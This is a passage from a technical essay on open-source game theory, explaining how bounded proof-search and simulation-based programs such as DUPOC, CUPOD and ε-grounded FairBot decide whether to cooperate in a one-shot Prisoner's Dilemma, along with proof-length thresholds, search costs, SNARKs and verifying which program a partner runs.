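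This is awkward, because CUPOD(k) looks like the nicer program. It gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt and never defects against a cooperator, and Critch and colleagues found that many readers expected it to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DUPOC(k). With a tiny budget, it does. Ten symbols are too few even to state the claims that the programs are looking for, so each program takes its default action:

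| | Budget of 10 symbols | Budget above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC(k) against its copy | both defect, 1 each | both cooperate, 2 each |
| CUPOD(k) against its copy | both cooperate, 2 each | both defect, 1 each |

A larger budget therefore helps a pair of DUPOCs and harms a pair of CUPODs. In the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, swapping C and D in any proof gives another proof of the same length, so DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy exactly when CUPOD(k) defects against its own.

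Critch and colleagues draw advice for human institutions from this. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they open their books to each other, a prediction of defection can become self-fulfilling. An organisation that expects to reveal its inner workings should therefore consider first changing its rule from "cooperate unless they are sure to defect" to "cooperate once we know that they will". Critch and colleagues also draft an affidavit for two such organisations to sign. Unlike a contract, it adds no enforcement, and its argument is openly circular. Both sides can read the document, so each knows that the other will cooperate, so both do. The theorem shows that circular arguments of this kind can be valid. But the affidavit also relies on inspection records showing that each organisation follows its rule, and most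 of the difficulty lies in establishing that.

People who know the bounded Löb theorem can still overlook a case in which it applies. DIMCID(k), another program from the 2022 paper, defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues set its match with CooperateBot as an exercise, marked it "easy" and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues use the theorem to refute this answer. CooperateBot always cooperates, so "if I cooperate, CooperateBot defects" is true only if DIMCID(k) defects. A short proof that DIMCID(k) defects can therefore be extended by a few lines into a proof of the condition on which it defects. By the theorem, DIMCID(k) then defects for large k, even though it was supposed to defect only to avoid exploitation and CooperateBot could never exploit it.

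CIMCIC(k), the cooperative counterpart, cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two copies avoid deadlock because a short proof that both cooperate would lead in a few lines to a proof of this condition, and so make both cooperate. Critch and colleagues apply the theorem with f(k) = k/2, which leaves half of the budget for the extra lines. For large k, CIMCIC(k) cooperates with its copy and also with DUPOC(k), although the two programs look for proofs of different statements.

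### Partners with different code and different budgets

Programs written by different people will usually have different budgets as well as different code. This creates a problem even for two DUPOCs, because the source code of DUPOC(n) contains the number n. If writing out n takes more than m symbols, DUPOC(m) cannot even state that DUPOC(n) cooperates, let alone prove it.

Critch deals with this by letting an agent consider longer proofs about longer programs. Let G be an increasing function, and let ℓ be the length of the opponent's source code in symbols. An agent A(k) is G-fair if S proves, for every k and every opponent, that A(k) cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that the opponent cooperates with A(k). DUPOC(k) has a fixed budget, so it is not G-fair, but it becomes G-fair if its owner adds G(ℓ) to its budget for each match.

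The theorem on unlike agents then applies to any two G-fair agents A and B. If G(ℓ) is greater than 6·f(2^ℓ), for a function f that meets the condition in the bounded Löb theorem, then there is a threshold r such that A(m) and B(n) cooperate whenever m and n are both greater than r. The budgets can differ by any amount, and the programs may have nothing in common except G-fairness.

The term 2^ℓ puts an upper limit on the opponent's budget based on the length ℓ of the opponent's code, since a number with ℓ binary digits is less than 2^ℓ. This term adds little to the required allowance because f can grow barely faster than a logarithm, which cancels the exponential. If the checking overhead is linear, f(k) = lg k · lg lg k is enough, and G(ℓ) then only has to exceed 6·ℓ·lg ℓ. For a program with a million symbols, this is about 120 million symbols.

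G-fairness specifies when an agent must cooperate, but never requires it to defect. CooperateBot is therefore G-fair, so the theorem covers agents that any opponent can exploit. PrudentBot is not G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot despite an easy proof that CooperateBot cooperates. An agent that is both G-fair and unexploitable, such as DUPOC with the extended budget, still cooperates with every G-fair partner once the budgets are large enough.

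"Every" has two restrictions. First, S must be able to prove that the partner is G-fair, so the theorem does not cover a program that always behaves fairly but for reasons too complicated to prove. Second, the threshold r depends on the particular pair A and B. A program with a large budget may be above the threshold for one partner and below it for another, and the theorem gives it no way to tell which.

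Critch and colleagues suggest that DUPOCs could have a powerful effect on a population, because they reward partners whose cooperation is easy to verify and partners who do the same. They leave the conditions for this as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a small case with eight programs, including DUPOC(k), CUPOD(k), CooperateBot and DefectBot. A program's share of the population grew whenever it earned more than the average. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation. In some, only DUPOC survived, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and one other program that cooperates with both. This result assumes one answer to an unsettled question about proof lengths, which affects two of DUPOC's matches. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation. These results are encouraging, but the simulation deducted nothing from payoffs for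 proof search, and eight hand-picked programs are a very small sample of those people could write.

### Programs that cooperate with probability q

Critch and colleagues say that, roughly speaking, these results do not depend on the rigidity of logic. They support this with PDUPOC(k,q), a program that acts partly at random. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. Otherwise it defects.

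The claim "PDUPOC(k,q) cooperates with its copy with probability at least q" is self-fulfilling, so the theorem applies with f(k) = k. For large k, each copy defects with probability 1 − q. The probability that at least one defects is at most 2(1 − q), so both cooperate with probability at least 1 − 2(1 − q) = 2q − 1.

For q = 0.95, the probability that both copies cooperate is at least 0.90, and exactly 0.90 if they never defect at the same time. If their random choices are independent, the probability is q², or 0.9025. With the payoffs used here, each player expects 1.95 in both cases, compared with 2 for a pair of DUPOCs.

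PDUPOC is no longer strictly unexploitable. With q = 0.95, in up to 5% of matches against a copy of itself, it cooperates while the copy defects, and it receives a payoff of 0.

A program also fails to cooperate with its copy if it requires a higher probability of cooperation than it offers. Suppose it searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least 0.95, and cooperates with probability 0.94 if it finds one. If it found such a proof about its copy, the copy would find one too and cooperate with probability 0.94. The proven statement would then be false, which is impossible because S is sound. Both copies therefore find no proof and always defect, so each receives a payoff of 1 instead of the roughly 1.95 it would receive if both cooperated with probability 0.95.

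Only the actions are random in this example. The program still reasons by formal proof, which is different from being 95% confident in a conclusion. *Math for AI safety* notes that an agent facing unfamiliar code may need this kind of graded confidence before it has any proof. It points to logical induction, a theory in which a bounded reasoner assigns something like probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Critch and colleagues list the abilities another kind of reasoner would need for the proof of the bounded theorem to apply to it. It must be able to represent numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and refer to its own derivations and the resources they use. They argue that any highly general reasoner would have these abilities. That is a reason to look for similar effects in other kinds of reasoners, though nobody has derived them for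 reasoners that make mistakes.

### How large does the budget have to be?

All of the cooperative results above hold "for large k". Neither Critch's papers nor the 2022 paper give a number.

Stevens (2016) objected in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* that there might be no usable threshold. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic are true of the ordinary whole numbers, but also of non-standard models, which contain additional "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. If the threshold were one of these, no program that anyone could run would ever reach it.

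This worry seems mistaken. The threshold k₂ is an ordinary number, which we find from outside S by working out where the inequalities in steps 7 and 9 begin to hold. S then proves p(k) for all k above k₂, and anything a sound system proves is true of the ordinary numbers, even if other structures also satisfy its axioms. DUPOC(k) also searches through finite strings of symbols, not inside a model of arithmetic. But Stevens was right to be suspicious of the threshold, since an ordinary number can still be far too large to use.

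To illustrate how the threshold depends on the constants, suppose that e* = 10 and c = 1,000 (both figures are invented). With g(k) = √k, step 9 requires 1,000·lg k to be less than √k, which holds from just under 900 million symbols. Step 7 is satisfied long before that. But √k was an arbitrary choice, and with g(k) = k/22 the same constants give a threshold of about 410,000. At 5,000 symbols per page, changing g reduces the budget from nearly 180,000 pages to about 80, although the change affects only the proof and not the programs.

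So even if someone worked out the true constants, the resulting threshold would only be an upper limit on the budget at which reliable cooperation begins. The theorem doesn't cover budgets below that threshold, so the programs might start to cooperate at a much smaller budget. They might also cooperate at one budget below the threshold and defect at a slightly larger one.

*Math for AI safety* still listed the explicit threshold as an open problem in September 2026. The problem is to find how many symbols a proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can need when the premise has a proof of a given length. It says that a polynomial limit with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first step, it suggests programming the proof search for two specific agents in a weak proof system and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

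The same problem statement mentions an "internal domination" that somebody still has to establish for a specific system. This probably refers to the inequalities in steps 7 and 9, which must be provable in S and not just true. Proving them should be routine for f(k) = k. The statement also refers to a "repaired cooperation argument", which suggests a gap in the original. The self-play result for DUPOC doesn't depend on how this is resolved, because Duclaux and colleagues proved it again and had Lean check the proof.

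Their version doesn't specify how large the budget must be either. They label each result as holding either at every budget or only at every sufficiently large budget. DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot at every budget, but cooperates with its copy only at sufficiently large budgets. But their proof system is fully specified, including how it counts symbols, so the constants now have definite values that somebody could try to calculate.

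A known threshold would still limit only the length of the proof, and not the time that a program needs to find it.

The theorem also covers only some of the agents from the unbounded theory. It works for claims that a proof would make true, such as "we both cooperate". To cooperate with a DUPOC, PrudentBot also needs a proof that a search fails. Finding that proof would not make the search fail, so the self-fulfilling argument does not apply. Critch and colleagues therefore list a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. They also ask for a bounded version of provability logic that tracks the length of the proof behind every □. With it, one could extend the program that computes matches between the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues to report how large a budget each agent needs as well as who cooperates.

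## If a short proof exists, can an agent find it in time?

A proof can be short and still take far too long to find. The bounded Löb theorem guarantees that, for large k, some string of at most k symbols proves that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate. But DUPOC(k) has no way to identify that string in advance.

Suppose a proof is 300 bits long, about as much information as 37 characters of ordinary text. There are 2³⁰⁰ strings of this length, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A machine that had tested a billion billion strings every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10³⁵. If somebody points to the right string, the same machine can check it almost instantly. A formal proof of only 300 bits would be very short. If the proof filled a quarter of a page, or 10,000 bits, the number of candidates would have 3,011 digits.

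A larger budget ensures that the proof fits, but it doesn't shorten the search, because the program still has to check all the wrong strings that come before the proof. If it tries shorter strings first, the time for a successful search depends on the length of the shortest proof and hardly at all on k. A failed search has to go through every string within the budget, so a larger k makes DUPOC(k) slower against DefectBot.

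### Gödel's question

Alphabetical search is crude, so we should ask whether a cleverer method could be fast. In a letter to John von Neumann in March 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how quickly the number of steps needed to decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols must grow with n, even on the best possible machine. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, because one could choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

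Complexity theorists now regard the letter as an early form of the P versus NP problem. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. It is in P if a computer can find the answer in polynomial time without a certificate.

The input is a sentence φ and a budget k, and the question is whether S has a proof of φ with at most k symbols. The natural certificate is the proof, and whether it is short enough depends on how we write k. In unary notation, k is a row of k strokes, so the proof is no longer than the input and the checker handles it in polynomial time. The problem is therefore in NP. In decimal notation, a budget of one million takes only seven digits, but the proof may have a million symbols. The certificate can then be exponentially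 longer than the input, so this argument no longer shows that the problem is in NP. Unary notation suits our purposes better because an agent with budget k needs at least enough time to read a proof of k symbols.

The problem is also as hard as any in NP. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for some assignment of values. A fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. If a suitable assignment exists, S has a fairly short proof of this, consisting of the assignment and the calculation of the formula's value. If none exists, S cannot prove that one does, because S is sound. A fast method for deciding whether short proofs exist would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

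Most complexity theorists expect that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Even if they are right, only the worst cases must be hard. Software routinely solves satisfiability problems with very large numbers of variables, because the problems people care about often have structure it can use. So if P and NP differ, no agent can quickly find every short proof about every opponent, but an agent might still quickly find the proofs it needs against the opponents it is likely to meet.

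### Trying the right proof first

Critch and colleagues give roughly this answer to the objection that their agents are infeasible. They agree that alphabetical search is "terribly inefficient", but the bounded Löb theorem does not depend on the order in which a program tries the strings. If the first string is the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, both programs stop within a tiny fraction of a second and play C. For cases where the proof does not come first, they suggest heuristic search like that in HOL and Coq, programs that help people write formal proofs and can fill in many of the steps.

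They are right that the order affects only the running time, not the move. But a proof can be put first only if somebody has written it out as a string in S, and nobody seems to have done this. Duclaux and colleagues proved in Lean that the string exists, but one step of their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a proof exists without producing one. A program could use their 159,000 lines of Lean to confirm that DUPOC's search succeeds, but it would still not have the string DUPOC is searching for.

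Putting the known proof first takes more than pasting it into the program. The proof is about the program's own source code, so if the code and the proof each contained the other in full, each would be longer than the other. The program instead has to store a template of the proof and insert a compact description of its own code when it runs, which is a standard technique for programs that refer to themselves.

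A bigger difficulty arises when the heuristics find nothing. The bounded Löb theorem applies to DUPOC(k) because any proof within the budget would make it cooperate, and only an exhaustive search guarantees this. If the program keeps the exhaustive search as a fallback for when the heuristics fail, the theorem still applies, and two DUPOCs with the right proof at the top of their lists never reach the fallback. Against DefectBot, however, the program does reach it and will not answer in time. If its owner replaces the fallback with a time limit, the program defects against DefectBot in time and remains unexploitable, but the theorem no longer applies to it.

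Critch and colleagues also point out a trade-off between how fast the check runs and how much the two programs may differ. A prepared proof works only for programs whose details it covers. If all programs follow one template, a single prepared proof may work for them all, but this approach begins to resemble the exact-copy program with a more tolerant comparison.

They asked, as an open problem, whether someone can implement DUPOC with heuristic search in HOL or Coq so that two copies run, halt and cooperate on an ordinary retail computer. They also asked how much the two implementations can differ before this stops working. They conjectured that such an implementation is possible, but nobody appears to have published such a run. Duclaux and colleagues work on four other problems from the same list, but they call the search "computationally impractical" and prove what the programs do without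 running them.

Language-model agents wrote most of their project's Lean code in about two months, and Lean checked all of it. About 96,000 of the lines go towards proving a single fact, that S can verify its own bounded proofs with polynomial overhead. So machines can find long and difficult proofs about these programs, at least when people design the definitions and the statements to prove. But two months of work before the game is very different from a search that a program completes after it first sees its opponent's code.

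### Letting the partner supply the proof

The people who wrote a program are usually in the best position to prove things about it, so they could send a proof along with the code. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s under the name "proof-carrying code". A computer that receives a program from a stranger also receives a proof that the program obeys some rule, such as never writing to memory reserved for other programs. The computer only has to run a proof checker. It does not need to trust the sender, because a false claim has no valid proof.

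For a proof of a million symbols, this replaces a hopeless search with a check that takes time proportional to the proof's length. Removing the search altogether goes wrong when both players submit programs that cooperate exactly when the string they receive is a valid proof that their partner cooperates. Suppose the players are Alice and Bob. Alice's program cooperates only if Bob's string is valid, so the obvious proof that her program cooperates has to go through Bob's string and check it, which makes her proof longer than his. By the same reasoning, his must be longer than hers, so no such pair of proofs exists.

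The solution is to treat the string as a hint. Each program keeps its exhaustive search but first checks the string its partner sent. Any proof within the budget would still make the program cooperate, so the Löbian argument works, and a good hint lets both programs finish after one check. A bad hint adds almost no computation, but the program must then run the original search.

Somebody still has to find the proof, but they can do it before the game and with much more computing power than the program has. They also need to know who the opponent is, because the proof has to show that their program cooperates with that particular opponent. A company could save work by proving once that its program cooperates with every opponent of a certain kind. It would then only have to prove, for each match, that the opponent is of that kind.

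Some proofs are too long even to read. Cryptographers deal with this with SNARKs, or "succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". Someone who has carried out a long computation produces a small file that others can use to check the result with much less work than repeating the computation. In a zero-knowledge version, the file reveals nothing else, so a partner could show that it has a valid proof without disclosing the proof. But an "argument" in this sense is weaker than a proof in S, because a sender with enough computing power could produce a convincing file for a false claim. A program that relies on SNARKs is therefore unexploitable only as long as nobody breaks the cryptography.

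SNARKs can also cover agents that nobody knows how to prove anything general about, such as neural networks. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the methods of that time worked for networks the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that was already small by 2023, and took 10 to 20 times as long as running the network. That figure is now old. A SNARK shows what the network did with one input, but not what it would do with others.

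One output can be enough if the players don't have to move simultaneously. Suppose Bob submits a short program that plays C if it receives a valid file showing that Alice's network played C in this match, and D otherwise. Alice's network can easily understand this program. If it plays C and sends the file, it gets 2, and if it plays D, it gets 1. This requires no Löbian argument, but Alice has to move first, so it is no longer the original game.

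### Which program is running?

S can prove that a program with a certain text plays C, but not that the partner's computer is running that text. Bob could send Alice the source code of a DUPOC, with a valid proof that it will cooperate, and then run DefectBot. No improvement in proof search would help Alice, because the proof is about a program that Bob isn't running.

Sun and colleagues find the same gap in research on learning agents. Some learning methods assume that an agent can see its opponent's parameters (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves), but the agent needs evidence that the opponent is running the parameters it reported to use them safely. Sun and colleagues distinguish two approaches. One is to build the guarantee into the system with cryptography. If the game accepts only moves that come with a valid SNARK showing that the published program produced them,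 it doesn't matter what else Bob has on his computer. The other is to assume that people are honest, monitor them, and penalise those who cheat. In 2023 most deployed systems used the second approach because it was cheaper. It works badly when cheating once can earn more than the penalty takes away, and Sun and colleagues mention incidents with losses of $20 million.

Many owners will not want to publish their parameters. They could instead show them in confidence to a mediator, who would then vouch for them. But an agent could bribe the mediator to misreport its parameters, and Sun and colleagues argue that the mediator would run no risk in accepting, because no single agent could show that anybody had cheated. Agents who realise this may go back to guessing their opponents' actions from past behaviour, and lose the gains expected from transparency.

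Another option is special hardware that signs a statement of which program it has loaded. Alice then has to trust the manufacturer and believe that Bob cannot tamper with a chip in his own building. Blockchains avoid this by running the submitted program in public, on many computers at once. But the participants who decide the order of transactions can see other people's programs before they take effect. Sun and colleagues explain that these participants can simulate the programs as often as they like and insert a profitable transaction of their own just before or after.

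### Running the opponent instead

If the opponent's program works out its move quickly and without analysing other agents, an agent can run the program and see what it does instead of searching for a proof. Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof "two sides of the same coin", because the record of a completed run is a proof of how the program behaves. But, as before, two programs that simply run each other never finish.

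Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a small amount of unconditional cooperation. His program is known as the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a probability greater than zero:

```
with probability ε: play C
otherwise: run the opponent's program against this one
           and play whatever it plays
```

When two copies play each other, the first chooses at random whether to cooperate outright or simulate the second. Each simulated copy chooses the same way, so the simulations continue until one copy cooperates outright. Every program further up the chain then repeats the move of the program it simulated, so two copies always cooperate.

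The expected length of the chain is easy to calculate. Let L be the average number of runs, including the outermost one. There is always one run, and with probability 1 − ε another chain of the same kind follows:

L = 1 + (1 − ε)L, so L = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.01, the program needs 100 runs on average, and the chance of needing more than 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. The number of runs has no upper limit, so the program halts with probability 1 but isn't guaranteed to halt by any fixed time. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, which gives the program in a few lines of Python, lists potentially long run times among the program's weaknesses. These run times are still very short compared with a search through 10⁹⁰ strings.

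To see when two copies are in equilibrium, suppose that Player 1 submits a different program, which plays C with probability p. It receives the same input in a simulation as in the real match, so it cannot tell which of them it is in, and p is the same in both. Player 2's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player gets 1, plus 2 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 for cooperating. Player 1 therefore expects

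1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is less than ½, this increases with p and reaches its maximum of 2 at p = 1, so Player 1 cannot do better than cooperate. If ε is greater than ½, Player 1 does best by always defecting, which gives more than 2. Two copies are therefore in equilibrium exactly when ε is at most ½.

The grim trigger strategy has the same threshold in the repeated game, where cooperation is worthwhile if the weight γ of the next round is at least ½. Oesterheld compares his program to "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and the real match to the last, and 1 − ε plays the role of γ, which is why the thresholds match. He also turns strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs for the one-shot versions, and proves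 that the programs inherit properties of the strategies.

Unlike DUPOC, the program is slightly exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so for ε = 0.01 its expected payoff is 0.99 and DefectBot's is 1.02. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain in proportion. Like FairBot, the program cooperates with CooperateBot.

### Simulation compared with proof

The main advantage of simulation is that the program doesn't have to prove anything about its opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) points out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but anyone who has the network can run it. Unlike the exact-copy program, a simulating program also treats two opponents alike if they act alike.

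Critch and colleagues reply that proof can be faster than simulation if a program first tries the hypotheses that would end the loop of mutual reasoning. This is plausible when the right proof is already at the top of the program's list, since checking one string may well take less time than running an opponent 100 times. But nobody has shown that a program could find the right hypothesis for an unfamiliar opponent, whereas the simulating program needs no preparation.

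Simulation-based and proof-based programs can in principle cooperate with each other. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), Oesterheld shows that his simulating program is compatible with the proof-based FairBots, essentially because playing against his program is like playing against a copy of oneself. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program is certain to cooperate too. A proof that FairBot cooperates would therefore lead FairBot to cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. This won't save any time in practice, because a program that simulates a DUPOC has to run DUPOC's proof search.

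### What simulating programs can sustain

With three players, the simple program may never halt. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average, which is more than one if ε is below ½. A run ends if the program cooperates outright or if both simulations it starts end, so the probability q that a run ends satisfies q = ε + (1 − ε)q². For ε below ½, the relevant solution is q = ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, q is 1/9, so a run goes on forever with probability 8/9.

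Cooper and colleagues fix this by having each program set at the start how deep its simulations can go. The program receives a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and counts how many come before the first one that is less than ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, but gives them the sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front. Programs of the same kind then get a lower count, so the simulations cannot go deeper than the original count. The program also receives the whole simulated history, not just the last move, so it can use strategies with a longer memory, such as grim trigger.

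These programs halt with probability 1, but if at least two of them have ε below ½, their expected running time is infinite. Each level multiplies the number of simulations by at least the number of players, while the chance of reaching that level falls only by a factor of 1 − ε. But almost all of the simulations are repeats, because with n players there are only n different ones at each level. A program that stores its results can look them up instead of running the simulations again. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected time is then polynomial in 1/ε, as long as the strategies are quick to compute.

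If the programs all read the same random sequence, they can sustain about the same range of payoffs as Tennenholtz obtained from exact copies, without needing identical texts. If each program has its own random sequence, this still holds in games where every player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, but it can fail in other games.

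One reason is that a single simulation may not detect occasional cheating often enough. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to Player 2, in which case it doubles. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose Player 1's program simulates Player 2's program once and sends the money if it sees a return of $4. If Player 2's program always returns $4, Player 2 gets $2. A program that keeps everything with probability ¼ would receive the money ¾ of the time and keep an average of $3 when it does, so it expects $2.25. If Player 1's program instead simulates twice and requires a return of $4 both times, cheating with probability ¼ yields only $1.69. No other probability of cheating yields more than $2 either, so always returning $4 is now a best reply.

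Two simulations are possible here because Player 2's program simulates nobody. In other games, no arrangement of this kind is enough. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates with 30 gold pieces, who get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects against two cooperators gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. If any two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9. Suppose Pirate 1's program defects with probability ¾, and the programs of Pirates 2 and 3 hire the lawyer whenever their simulations show her defecting. Her program can base its choice on a random number that stays the same throughout any one player's simulations. Each of the other two players' simulations then shows her defecting with probability ¾, independently of the other player's simulations and of what she actually does.

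Both hire the lawyer in 9/16 of matches, and she gets 9. In the remaining 7/16, she gets 14 if she defects and 10 if she doesn't, for an average of 13. Her expected payoff is 10.75, more than the 10 she gets by cooperating. If the others punish her by defecting instead, she still expects about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation alone cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates. Their proof does not cover programs that punish others by refusing to halt. On any given run, a simulation-based program simulates to a certain depth, and the others can detect its defection only if they simulate more deeply. A program that defects only when its own depth is large will therefore often go undetected. Exact-copy programs can sustain cooperation in this game because they compare the whole text and so detect the altered program every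 time, whereas simulation shows only samples of what a program does. Simulation does, however, tolerate harmless differences between programs.

A simulation may also give the wrong answer if the opponent's move depends on private information that the simulation lacks. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends Oesterheld's approach to such games, and also ensures that the programs halt with more than two players. In one of its examples, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, so the country refuses and the war takes place. In the paper's framework, the country's program can disclose the information on condition that the other side's program will not use it to attack.

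## What if a partner will cooperate but the proof exceeds the budget?

Even if DUPOC(k) always has time to finish its search, it defects against a cooperating partner when the shortest proof of the partner's cooperation has more than k symbols.

CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, is such a partner. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k) for large k while CUPOD(k) cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues have now proved this in a preprint, for a specific proof system and every k. In this outcome, DUPOC's owner gets 3 and CUPOD's owner gets 0.

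### Why the match stayed open

DUPOC(k) searches for a proof that CUPOD(k) plays C, and CUPOD(k) plays C only if its own search fails. CUPOD(k) searches for a proof that DUPOC(k) plays D, and DUPOC(k) plays D only if its search fails. So each program needs a proof that the other program's search finds nothing. Three outcomes seemed possible:

- (C,C), if DUPOC(k) finds its proof
- (D,D), if CUPOD(k) finds its proof
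- (D,C), if neither does

The bounded Löb theorem doesn't settle the choice between them. It would apply if S could prove, for all large k at once, that a short proof of "CUPOD(k) plays C" implies that CUPOD(k) plays C. That short proof would make DUPOC(k) cooperate. But S would also have to prove that CUPOD(k) hasn't found a proof that DUPOC(k) defects. That step would require S's own soundness, which S cannot prove.

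The symmetry between DUPOC and CUPOD is not enough to prove that the outcome is (D,C). Critch and colleagues considered the argument that the two programs are mirror images and so should play opposite actions, which leaves only (D,C) because DUPOC(k) is unexploitable. They wrote that this argument "isn't quite valid". Swapping the letters C and D in DUPOC's code does produce CUPOD's code, but both programs call the same proof checker, which the swap leaves unchanged. If the checker's proof system treats C and D differently, a proof about one program may have no equally short counterpart about the other.

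### Exchanging C and D

Duclaux and colleagues solve this by choosing a system with the symmetry built in. Their S is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for C and one for D, and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They include the axiom in both orders, so exchanging the two symbols turns one version into the other. Every symbol adds one to the length of a proof, so exchanging C and D throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length.

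Inside S, a program is represented by a number, and an ordinary numeral contains neither of the new symbols, so a sentence about DUPOC(k) would still be about DUPOC(k) after the symbols are exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program with a recipe. The recipe starts from whichever of the two mirror-image programs has the smaller code number, then fills in the two actions using the symbols for C and D in one order or the other. Exchanging the symbols reverses the order, which turns the name of DUPOC(k) into the name of CUPOD(k).

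The match can then be settled in four steps:

1. Exchanging C and D turns "CUPOD(k) plays C against DUPOC(k)" into "DUPOC(k) plays D against CUPOD(k)". These are the statements that DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) try to prove.
2. A proof of either statement gives an equally long proof of the other, so both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DUPOC(k) would play C, although CUPOD(k) had found a proof that it plays D. S is sound, so this is impossible.
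4. Both searches therefore fail, DUPOC(k) plays D and CUPOD(k) plays C.

This result doesn't require k to be large, so it has no unknown threshold, unlike the results from the bounded Löb theorem. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any program in their system takes the opposite action from its mirror image when the two play each other.

Both statements in step 1 are true, and S can prove them by recording the two failed searches in full, but every proof of either is longer than k symbols. So for every shared budget k, CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k), but DUPOC(k) cannot verify that it will.

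When DUPOC(k) cannot verify that CUPOD will cooperate, CUPOD's owner loses out, while DUPOC(k)'s owner gets 3, the best payoff in the game. CUPOD's owner could do better by submitting DefectBot, which would get 1, or DUPOC(k), which would get 2 if k is large, so the pair is not a program equilibrium.

The theorem answers the 2022 question only for this system S, while Critch and colleagues asked about any extension of Peano Arithmetic that meets some efficiency conditions. In a system that wrote C as 0 and D as 1, proofs would have no exact mirror images, because arithmetic treats 0 and 1 differently. The exchange argument alone doesn't rule out that the outcome depends on this encoding, though it would be strange if it did.

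### The cost of certifying a failure

In this match, each program would have needed a failure certificate, a proof that some other proof search finds nothing. One might hope that whenever a search with budget k fails, S can prove the failure within k symbols too. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is false with a program they call AntiBot:

```
search the proofs of at most k symbols
for one that AntiBot plays D against AntiBot
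if there is one: play C
otherwise: play D
```

Suppose S has a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot plays D against its copy. AntiBot finds the proof and plays C. But S is sound, so AntiBot plays D, which is a contradiction. No such proof exists, so the search fails and AntiBot plays D. The statement is therefore true, but S has no proof of it of at most k symbols.

AntiBot plays D when its search fails, so a failure certificate for this search would give a proof that AntiBot plays D in a few more lines. The certificate and those extra lines together must therefore be longer than the search's budget. Gödel used a similar construction in his first incompleteness theorem, with a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. That sentence has no proof at all if the system is consistent, whereas S can prove what AntiBot does by going through all the candidate strings.

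When two DUPOCs meet, a short proof that they cooperate exists because such a proof would make them cooperate. No short proof that AntiBot defects can exist, because such a proof would make it cooperate. Many other statements about programs are true only because some search fails, and proving them would not affect whether they are true.

### A partner that cooperates with almost everybody

Nobody would have much reason to submit AntiBot. But certificates also matter for a program with an ordinary-looking rule, which Duclaux and colleagues call CupodTrollBot:

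```
search the proofs of at most k symbols
for one that the opponent is CUPOD(k)
if there is one: play D
otherwise: play C
```

CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's program is literally CUPOD(k). DUPOC(k) is a different program, so no such proof exists, of any length. The search therefore fails whatever the budget, and CupodTrollBot cooperates with DUPOC(k).

DUPOC(k) now needs a proof, within k symbols, that CupodTrollBot cooperates. CupodTrollBot cooperates because its search finds no proof that DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) are the same program. S can easily prove that the programs are different, but it must also prove that it has no short proof that they are the same. If that proof fits into DUPOC's budget, both programs cooperate and get 2 each. If it doesn't, DUPOC(k) defects and gets 3, and CupodTrollBot gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues prove both conditional statements for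 large k, but whether the proof fits is an open problem.

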